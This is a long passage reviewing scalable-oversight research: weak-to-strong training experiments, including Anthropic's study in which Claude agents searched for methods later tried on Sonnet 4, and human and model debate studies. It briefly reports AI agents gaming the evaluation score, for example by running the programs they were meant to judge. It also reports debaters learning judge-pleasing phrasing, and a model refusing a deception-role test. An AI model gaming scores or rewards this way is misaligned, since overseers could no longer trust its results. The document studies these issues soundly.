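Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher values mean that the models' mistakes overlap more.

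For the weak-to-strong experiment, Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of up to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original datasets. They trained every student with the confidence loss. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy. The students averaged 75.1% before weak-to-strong training and 82.5% afterwards, compared with 86.3% when trained on correct labels. These averages imply a PGR of 0.46.

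Students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity (κ) and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, because a student that starts out poor at a task disagrees with a good supervisor and has more to learn. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation fell to −0.35, which accounts for about an eighth of the remaining variation. Similarity also varied mostly between tasks and very little between model pairs on the same task, so the result is weak evidence that choosing a less similar supervisor would improve the student.

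They then split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling had answered correctly, to see where the gains came from.

| Who answered correctly | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Both supervisor and ceiling | About 97% |
| Only the ceiling | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 42.2% |
| Neither | About 12% |

When only the ceiling was right, the student's correct answers must have come from its own knowledge, as Burns and colleagues had proposed. But the student also got 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor answered correctly. Chance explains some of this, since retraining a model on a different half of the data changes about a tenth of its answers. The rest suggests that the student learned facts from its supervisor that the larger model lacked. In that case the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit, and PGR could in principle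 exceed 1. Counting a question as correct if either the supervisor or the ceiling got it right gives 89.2%, though a real student could reach that only by choosing the correct answer whenever the two disagreed. That score is higher than both the student's and the ceiling's, which also counts against EleutherAI's suggestion that plain training already extracts nearly everything.

Goel and colleagues also tried SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B as supervisors, but left them out of these figures because on some tasks the students became less accurate than they had been before training. Cases where the supervisor is much weaker than the student are the most like the problem the method is meant to solve. EleutherAI's supervisor was the same size as the smallest one dropped. EleutherAI's positive PGRs mean that Llama ended up better than Qwen, which could have happened even if Qwen's labels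 did not improve Llama.

Goel and colleagues examined how similarity changes with capability, using the published answers of 130 open-weight models to two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher similarity (κ) in all 14 subjects of one collection and most tasks of the other. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers tune them on similar data. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. One alternative measure, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend.

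Goel and colleagues infer that weak-to-strong gains may shrink as models improve. This goes beyond their data, because they compared models of similar accuracy, whereas a weak supervisor and its student differ in accuracy by design. Burns and colleagues had found that larger students copied fewer of a small supervisor's errors. Neither study measured the overlap between human and model mistakes, which is the relevant overlap when people supervise a stronger system.

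*CritICL* (2026) provides more direct evidence on unequal models. It compares how often weak and strong models of the same family make various kinds of mistake. The rankings by frequency were very similar, with correlations of 0.91 for Qwen models and 0.88 for Llama. This is a reason for caution about pairs from a single family, although models can make the same kinds of mistake on different questions. Such pairs isolate the effect of size, but the supervisor's weaknesses may be unusually similar to the student's.

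Shared errors are also a danger with AI judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

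### Later studies that varied model size

Later work with open models has not produced a simple rule about the size gap between models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found larger gains when supervisor and student were closer in size. The gain was larger when the 3-billion model supervised the 7-billion one than when the 1.5-billion model supervised the 3-billion one, but the supervisor changed along with the student, so the comparison does not isolate the student's size. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student on the difference between two smaller models' outputs. Subtracting the outputs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from those of a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy in mathematics by 6.0 points, compared with 4.7 when the model subtracted had 1.7 billion parameters.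 Here a wider gap helped, but between the two models that produced the training signal rather than between supervisor and student.

There is also some evidence that weak-to-strong training can fail as the student grows. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) applied it to pretraining, where students learned to predict text partly from a teacher model's predictions. Smaller teachers still improved larger students on downstream tasks and on unfamiliar text. But on text like the training data, the 8-billion-parameter student did worse with every smaller teacher than without one. Someone who tested only smaller students, or only downstream accuracy, could have missed this.

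The amount of weakly labelled data may matter as well as the models' sizes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simplified models mathematically and finds that an intermediate number of weak labels works best. It cites a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which too many labels eventually erased the student's advantage, even when the gap in capacity was wide. The guarantee in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), derived for linear regression, also requires training to stop at the right number of examples. EleutherAI and Goel and colleagues each trained for three passes over a limited set of labels, so their positive results might not hold for a developer who collects far more.

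## Anthropic's 2026 test of a small-model method on Claude Sonnet 4

OpenAI's and EleutherAI's experiments leave open whether a method developed on small models also works on the large ones that companies deploy. Anthropic tested this directly and published the results in April 2026. AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods using two small open models, and researchers then tried one of the resulting methods on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the work in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They did part of it through Anthropic's research fellowship.

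### The model pair and the search

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the chat version of the model that EleutherAI had used. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters and belongs to a later generation, so the gap between them reflects newer training as well as size. Wen and colleagues wanted a wide gap, a supervisor that did better than chance, and fast experiments. With this pair, each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that all projects in the fellowship use open-weight models.

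The researchers prepared three tasks, each with two possible answers: deciding which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The agents searched only on the chat task. That task resembles the reward-modelling task in OpenAI's study, where plain fine-tuning usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods. These were plain training on the weak labels, training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, drawing out the student's own answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

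Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each could train models in its own workspace, exchange findings and code with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The workspaces contained no correct labels. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Model use and training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Some agents gamed the score, for example by running the programs they were supposed to judge, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

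The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 454* that supplying the directions was the only meaningful role people played. His description leaves out the people who built the tasks, the scoring and the baselines.

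The comparison with the human baseline is uneven. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents started from the researchers' code and were free to invent new ones. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the human work would have cost $16,800 before computing costs, close to the agents' total cost.

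### How the winning methods work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93 on the chat task. They do not name the method that reached 0.97.

The method that scored 0.93 uses the fact that the better of two replies stays better when their order changes. It shows the student every pair in both orders and fits a probe to the student's internal activations to find a signal that reverses when the order does. This takes no labels, but it does not determine which end of the signal means "better", so the method chooses the interpretation that agrees with the supervisor on most examples. It then builds a training set in which examples appear more often if the probe and supervisor confidently agree, and rarely if they disagree. The student trains on this set once.

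In the next stage, the method makes small random changes to the student's LoRA parameters and moves towards the changes that raise a fitness score, averaged over 200 unlabelled training examples:

fitness = (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that the first reply shown is better, and p′ is that probability after the replies are swapped. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 is consistent and fairly confident, and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 both times favours whichever reply comes first, and scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The method repeats the procedure from 16 random starting points and averages the students' predictions, leaving out the extremes.

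The fitness score doesn't use labels, so a student that was consistently and confidently wrong would score as well as one that was right. The method therefore relies on what the student learned in pretraining, as OpenAI's confidence loss does. The confidence loss had not helped with reward modelling, but Qwen3-4B-Base could apparently already recognise good replies, at least in these public datasets.

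The method that the researchers later took to Sonnet 4 is called EM posterior, and it scored 0.78. It treats each weak label as the report of an unreliable witness and works out how far to believe it:

1. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders, and records how strongly the student leans each way. This gives a prior probability for each answer.
2. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's preference is stable across prompts.
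3. It combines the two by Bayes' rule into a corrected label, expressed as a probability.
4. It trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the trained student to estimate the supervisor's errors again, and repeats the correction and training.

In an invented example, the supervisor labels reply B as better, while the student's prior gives A a probability of 0.8. On examples of this kind, the supervisor picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The weight for A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the corrected label gives A a probability of two thirds, reversing the supervisor's choice. With a prior of 0.5, the weights would be 0.15 and 0.30, and B would remain the likelier answer. The method can therefore reverse a wrong label only when the untrained student's prior clearly favors the correct reply.

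The other three methods select or soften the weak labels. Overlap Density (0.75) keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation, for example because similar examples have the same label. Epiplexity (0.62) softens the labels on which the student makes little progress during training. MDL Curriculum (0.68) first trains the student on the half of the data the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of the data at a lower learning rate.

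MDL Curriculum is similar to a method the two researchers had tuned, which trains only on confident labels, and none of their methods scored above 0.23. A second pass over the full data may make that much difference. But the agents could score as many attempts as they liked, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

### From chat to mathematics, code and Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues first tried two of the methods on the mathematics and coding tasks, using the same pair of models. They could retune settings but not change the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics, but on code the student did worse than its supervisor.

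Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relies heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. They do not name the method, but their description fits EM posterior.

The researchers then applied EM posterior to Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best configuration they found improved the score on held-out data by half a point, which was within the noise. The announcement says this trial used the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated that claim when it reported that the winning method's effect vanished in production. The full report, which is more specific and probably right, identifies the method as EM posterior, which scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The study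 published no trial of the agents' best method on a production model.

It is also hard to tell how disappointing the half-point gain is, because Wen and colleagues report neither a supervisor's score nor a ceiling for Sonnet 4, and PGR can't be calculated without them. Half a point would be a quarter of the possible gain if only two points were available, but a fortieth if twenty were.

### Competing explanations for the failed transfer

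Anthropic attributes the failure partly to the agents' tendency to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. This could mean that the agents fitted noise in their test scores. Wen and colleagues concede that, with unlimited scoring, their test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning data for choosing among methods. A score on such data does not independently measure the chosen method. But the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, where a method that had only fitted noise in the chat scores should have failed.

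It could also mean that a method depends on a condition that the original models and data happened to meet. The evidence for this is stronger. EM posterior needs an untrained student with clear preferences, and the researchers found that the base model behind Sonnet 4 had only weak ones on the production data. When the prior is near 0.5, Bayes' rule leaves the supervisor's labels mostly unchanged, so training on the corrected labels is much like training on the weak ones. If EM posterior was also the method that failed on code, both failures had the same cause.

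Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences poorly. They had the model choose between A and B in a single token and took its preference from the probabilities of the two answers. Letting it reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities of longer continuations, might have revealed a clearer preference, but they did neither. Their explanation is plausible but untested. A similar forced choice had worked with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the crude measurement cannot be the whole explanation. Something about the production comparisons or the larger model must also have made the preferences harder to measure.

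Anthropic's remaining explanation is that it tried only one method, which is true. If 40% of the agents' methods transferred to large models, a trial of one method would still fail 60% of the time. The result is good evidence that a high PGR on a pair of small models does not guarantee a gain on a production model, but a single trial gives little information about how often such gains carry over.

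The trial on Sonnet 4 also does not isolate the effect of model size, because the student, its developer, the comparison data and the training system all differed from those in the Qwen experiments. Alibaba has released Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Running EM posterior on those with the same supervisor and chat data would have tested the effect of size more cleanly at modest cost.

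### What a fair transfer test would need

Small-model tests are useful to a developer if methods rank in roughly the same order on small models as on the large one. To check this, researchers would have to try several methods on the large model, including the older baselines and some that did badly on the small pair. They would need to include the failures because small-model results can also lead developers to discard good methods, as might have happened with OpenAI's confidence loss. Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models, but think both might work with more capable ones.

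Each method would need the same tuning budget on the large model, several repeats with different random seeds, and a reported supervisor score and ceiling. The final test data would have to be kept out of the search, and harder questions from the same source would not be enough. On mathematics and code, some of the agents' solutions exploited accidental patterns in the data and still passed the tests on harder problems, which contained the same patterns.

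Chen and colleagues met some of these conditions in August 2026, on a different problem. Their agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. No weak model supplied the labels. For each fault, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. The test questions and the existence of a further benchmark were hidden from them. The best methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. This supports the view that searching on one chat dataset was a weakness of the April study.

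A factor of 4.7 in model size is still small. Anthropic does not publish the size of Sonnet 4, but it is presumably much more than 4.7 times as large as a 4-billion-parameter model. The follow-up's check for side effects was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the samples were too small for the check to reject drops of that size.

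Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data directly on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the search closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The experiment did not test transfer from a small model, because the search ran on the large model itself, or weak-to-strong training, because the score came from an audit.

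Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a more general objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They cite the April study as an example of agents optimising against a measure of alignment. People must still judge whether the results hold outside the experiment, and they argue that this judgment is often unreliable. They expect optimisation to make it even less reliable, because the mistakes that survive will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Anthropic could catch the failure on Sonnet 4 only because it had held-out comparisons to score the model against.

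## Debates judged by people, 2022 to 2024

Debate experiments do not need a series of models, and some of the earliest used no AI at all, with people as both debaters and judges. Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) ran three experiments with human debaters and published the results in 2022 and 2023. Debate showed no benefit in the first two and a clear benefit in the third. Other researchers then had people judge debates between language models.

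### Stories the judge has not read

All three NYU experiments used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset the group had built from long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. On the hardest questions, most people given 45 seconds to search the story answered incorrectly, while everyone who read it without a time limit answered correctly.

A person becomes an expert on questions about a story by reading it, so the researchers could create a capability gap between debater and judge without a stronger model. This mattered in 2022, when language models could barely argue about a text of that length. Each new story also restores the gap, because the judge hasn't read it and general knowledge helps little with invented events. Someone who judges debates about chemistry, by contrast, gradually learns chemistry. The same person can also debate one story and judge the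 next.

### Written arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the simplest form of debate. They paid 14 freelance writers about $21 an hour to argue for the right or wrong answer to a question about a story, in up to 500 characters and with one to three quotes from the story. The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a paid reading test. Judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotes, and the story with the quotes and both arguments.

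Three people judged each question in each condition, which comes to about 4,400 judgments per condition for the 1,472 questions in the released dataset. On about half of the questions, hurried and careful readers had found the same wrong option tempting. The quotes raised accuracy on these questions from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%). In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

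In the earlier experiment, the writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers chose 32 judges from 144 applicants and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They earned 60 cents for a confident answer that was right and lost 60 cents if it was wrong.

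Judges who read the counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Judges who saw only the story and quotes were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, the arguments still made no measurable difference. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments answered the intended point.

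### Live debates at NYU

Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and colleagues ran the third experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and hid the story from the judge completely. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotes they chose, up to 250 characters per turn. The judge could also question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. In consultancy, the lone expert had twice as much space per turn.

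The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. They served as both debaters and judges, and NYU paid them by the hour. Their training continued throughout the study, as they learned the right answer after each session and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

Judges reported a probability for each answer and received a score of

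log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who gives 50% at the start and stops scores −1. One who reaches 90% after two extensions scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. The score rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

| Debaters | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
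|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and the debate transcripts were about a third shorter. Consultancy was so slow and misleading that its judges' scores averaged −1.24, worse than if they had answered 50% at the outset. Scores in debates averaged −0.89.

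With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the 95% margin on the advantage is about ten points either way, so the true advantage could be close to zero or as large as 20 points. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the pool of participants changed over that time, so the conditions differed in more than format. Adjusting for differences among judges left the result just significant, at p = 0.049.

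GPT-4's debates showed no advantage over its consultancies, but the margin of error is about 13 points, so the benefit could still be as large as the one with human debaters. GPT-4 also argued badly. About a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. When consultants argued for the wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for humans.

Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. Accuracy changed in those directions when people replaced GPT-4 as debaters and consultants, but neither change was statistically significant on its own. The researchers' analysis of judges' mistakes gives some further support. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which greater skill should make less common. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies,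 the judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which a more skilful consultant would make harder. These percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes in each format.

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and the 2022 studies did not: debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not look at the story. Withholding the story probably matters, because judges in 2022 got most questions right without any arguments, and reading the arguments took time from searching the story. An additional turn may matter less, since accuracy was the same after one turn as after two in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later NYU study with trained model debaters and a model judge.

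### Models replace the debaters

Anthropic also had a debate project in 2023, led by Ansh Radhakrishnan. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments on QuALITY in which versions of Claude 2 were both debaters and judge. The project planned to use human judges later, so the difficulties reported in the update are ones a laboratory had to deal with before it could usefully pay people to judge.

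Models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so the team went back to a single argument from each side, written without seeing the other side's. Because reinforcement learning was expensive and slow, they first used best-of-N sampling to check that more persuasive arguments were possible. Once training began, the debaters learned phrases that scored well with the judge. They opened arguments for wrong answers by saying that the right answer seemed correct "at first glance". Training the judge alongside the debaters removed this problem.

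The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during this joint training, but stronger debaters did not clearly make a given judge more accurate. According to the update, the biggest obstacle to better results was a shortage of tasks and data. Only 1,586 questions were available for training.

Hiding the story also worked less well with a model as judge. A version of Claude 2 that saw only the question and the two options was right 67% of the time. Either the wording of the options revealed something about the answer, or the model's pretraining data included the stories. Michael and colleagues had warned of the second possibility, since their stories are in the public domain and freely available online.

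Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested both human and model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which won a best-paper award at ICML. The debaters were strong language models, which the researchers made more persuasive through prompting and best-of-N sampling. Human judges who could not read the story being debated were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%, the same 28-point gain.

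*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk by one of the NYU researchers, reports that people also judged more accurately after debates than after consultancies. This differs from NYU's own result with GPT-4, and the most likely reason is the effort Khan and colleagues put into getting good arguments out of their models. They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The talk gives a reason to discount the consultancy result, which is that the model judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge who does that regardless of the truth is right only half the time.

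### How many judgments an experiment needs

Suppose a researcher expects judges to be 50% accurate in one condition and 60% in another. The usual formula for the number of independent judgments per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many.

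Fewer judgments are needed when accuracy is high, because results then vary less. Distinguishing 74% accuracy from 84%, the rates in NYU's human consultancies and debates, takes about 257 judgments per condition. NYU had 96 and 154 sessions, so a true ten-point difference would have reached significance a little less than half the time.

The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent, which is not the case when one person makes several. A careless judge is likely to be careless on all his questions. If each person makes m judgments, the required number grows by a factor of

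1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The NYU team's estimate of how much judges differed in skill implies a ρ of roughly 0.05 for human debates at accuracies of 50% to 60%, and a higher value for consultancies. At 20 judgments each, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the researcher needs 751 judgments per condition, from 38 people.

Asking a small group to judge more questions soon stops helping. If ρ is 0.05, judgments from 19 people provide no more information than 19 / 0.05 = 380 independent judgments, however many debates they judge. The loss of information is smaller if the same people judge in both conditions, as in Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study, because a good judge then raises both scores.

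The cost depends mostly on how long a judgment takes and how many people must be present. Judges in the one-turn study earned 15 cents per judgment, plus 40 cents if it was correct. At 65% accuracy and 90 seconds per question, this averages 41 cents per judgment, or $16.40 an hour. The table applies the same hourly rate to the two-turn study's five-minute limit. Its figures for live sessions are based on an assumed one hour per participant at $20 an hour, since NYU did not publish its pay rate or session length.

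| Design | 385 judgments per condition | 751 judgments per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Written arguments, 90 seconds | 10 hours, $158 | 19 hours, $308 |
| Written arguments, 5 minutes | 32 hours, $526 | 63 hours, $1,026 |
| Live debate between models, one human judge | 385 hours, $7,700 | 751 hours, $15,020 |
| Live debate between two people, one human judge | 1,155 hours, $23,100 | 2,253 hours, $45,060 |

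Adding a consultancy condition with a human expert and a human judge would raise the total cost of the last design to about $75,000. Replacing human debaters with models cuts a debate's wages by two thirds, before the cost of running the models. In the cheap designs, writing costs more than judging. Parrish and colleagues paid about $25 per story in their one-turn study for roughly 14 arguments, each for one side of a question, so arguing both sides of 385 questions would cost nearly $1,400.

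A funded university group could afford any of these amounts. Staff time may be the tighter limit. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to the final results, which they put down to the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk given soon after the study came out, Bowman says the student debaters came in for several hours a week over several months. Many later studies used models as judges to save money. In 2026, researchers gave 507 people and eight language models the same debates.

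Training a model through debate would need far more human judging than measuring debate's effect. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* expects such training to take an investment comparable to developers' current spending on RLHF, which he thinks favours organisations with large budgets for people and computing.

### Whether a hidden text resembles a gap in reasoning

Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story from the judge fairly imitates judging systems that know much more than the judge does. The debaters must select from material too large to show, as they would when drawing on a whole scientific literature. In the human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so they were not simply reading it piece by piece.

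Kenton and colleagues object that a judge who lacks only a document can follow the argument after seeing the relevant passage, and the experiments lend this some weight. In the 2022 one-turn study, quotes raised accuracy but arguments did not. The amount of quotation cannot explain NYU's later result, however, because human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%) and their judges did worse. Debate seems to have helped because each side faced an opponent with a reason to quote the passage it left out. This is good evidence that debate brings hidden facts to light, but much weaker evidence that it helps a judge who has all the facts and cannot follow the reasoning.

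Longer debates would not resolve this question on QuALITY. Bowman points out that the debaters would eventually quote the entire story, and the judge could then read it and ignore them.

Debaters cannot quote some kinds of knowledge. Michael and colleagues give the example of an intuition that an expert has built up from thousands of cases and may be unable to justify briefly. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a related problem in 2020, when they ran human debates at OpenAI, mainly on counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say with confidence which step was mistaken. Michael and colleagues saw little of this, but the problem has little chance to arise when debaters can settle a question with a quotation.

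In 2024, NYU researchers tried to create a real gap in understanding without hiding anything from the judges. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged what a short Python function would output. The judges saw the code and could search the web. Each pilot had ten debates, ten consultancies and five judges, who had previously worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments.

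In both pilots, judges were right in eight of ten debates. They were right in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second. Ten judgments per condition are far too few to compare the formats, but the consultancy scores revealed the more basic problem that dishonest consultants rarely fooled the judges. GPT-4 Turbo made vague arguments and contradicted itself. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to defending the right answer. On harder questions, the honest debaters made too many mistakes.

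The NYU researchers dropped the project in that form. They do not regard the result as evidence against debate, because a test of supervision needs a model that can mislead the supervisor. They thought an industry lab might find such a test easier to run, since it could have models never trained to avoid deception, or could do the large-scale training needed to make a model deceive persuasively. Fine-tuning the open-weight Llama 3 70B was another option, but they expected it to take a lot of work.

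## The same debates before 507 people and eight language models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cheaper model judges can replace people by showing both groups debates from the same set. María Victoria Carro, of the universities of Genoa and Buenos Aires, led the work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2026.

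A model judge can stand in for people in an experiment only if debate changes its verdicts in roughly the way it would change people's verdicts. A judge that doesn't meet this requirement may still be useful if its verdicts are right.

### The debates and the people

The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, and the false one is that the government supported exploratory research but lost interest after concluding they were not viable. Each false statement fits a broader false belief, in this case that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Domain experts did not check the statements.

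Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time in each round. The same group had found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) that judges favour the second speaker when debaters take turns. Swapping the order of the arguments turned 100 debates into 200, so the whole set required only 600 short statements. The researchers hid no text from the judges, so any advantage the debaters had came from what Opus 4.5 knew and how well it argued.

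The 2025 study also found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This probably helped the honest side, since Opus 4.5 would presumably answer correctly if asked whether Concorde flew.

The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the condition. Each person stated a general belief about the topic, chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again.

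| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0%, then 62.2% after discussion |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3%, then 57.1% after discussion |

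These groups add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the full 507. The researchers removed some people at random to balance the number with true general beliefs against the number with false ones, which may explain the difference.

The eight model judges made more than 75,000 judgments. Carro and colleagues do not say what these cost. A Brazilian AI governance centre and the Kairos Pathfinder Program funded the work, and the team paid for some of the model use with Anthropic credits it had won as a prize.

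### How much the debates helped people

In the plain debate condition, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Consultancy barely changed accuracy but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group started about ten points below the other four groups, which all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. If many people are guessing, a group that was unlucky the first time tends to do better on a second attempt, whatever it reads in between.

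People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it, so their answers can be combined with those from the plain debate condition. Across these 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points with a 95% margin of about five. The debates did help people, and the combined figure is better evidence of this than the published headline result.

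The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy differed by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. A significant gain in one condition but not the other does not establish a difference between them.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people scored about the same on a new question as on the one debated. But the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse on the new question to 15 points better, and accuracy on the new question was not significantly above chance.

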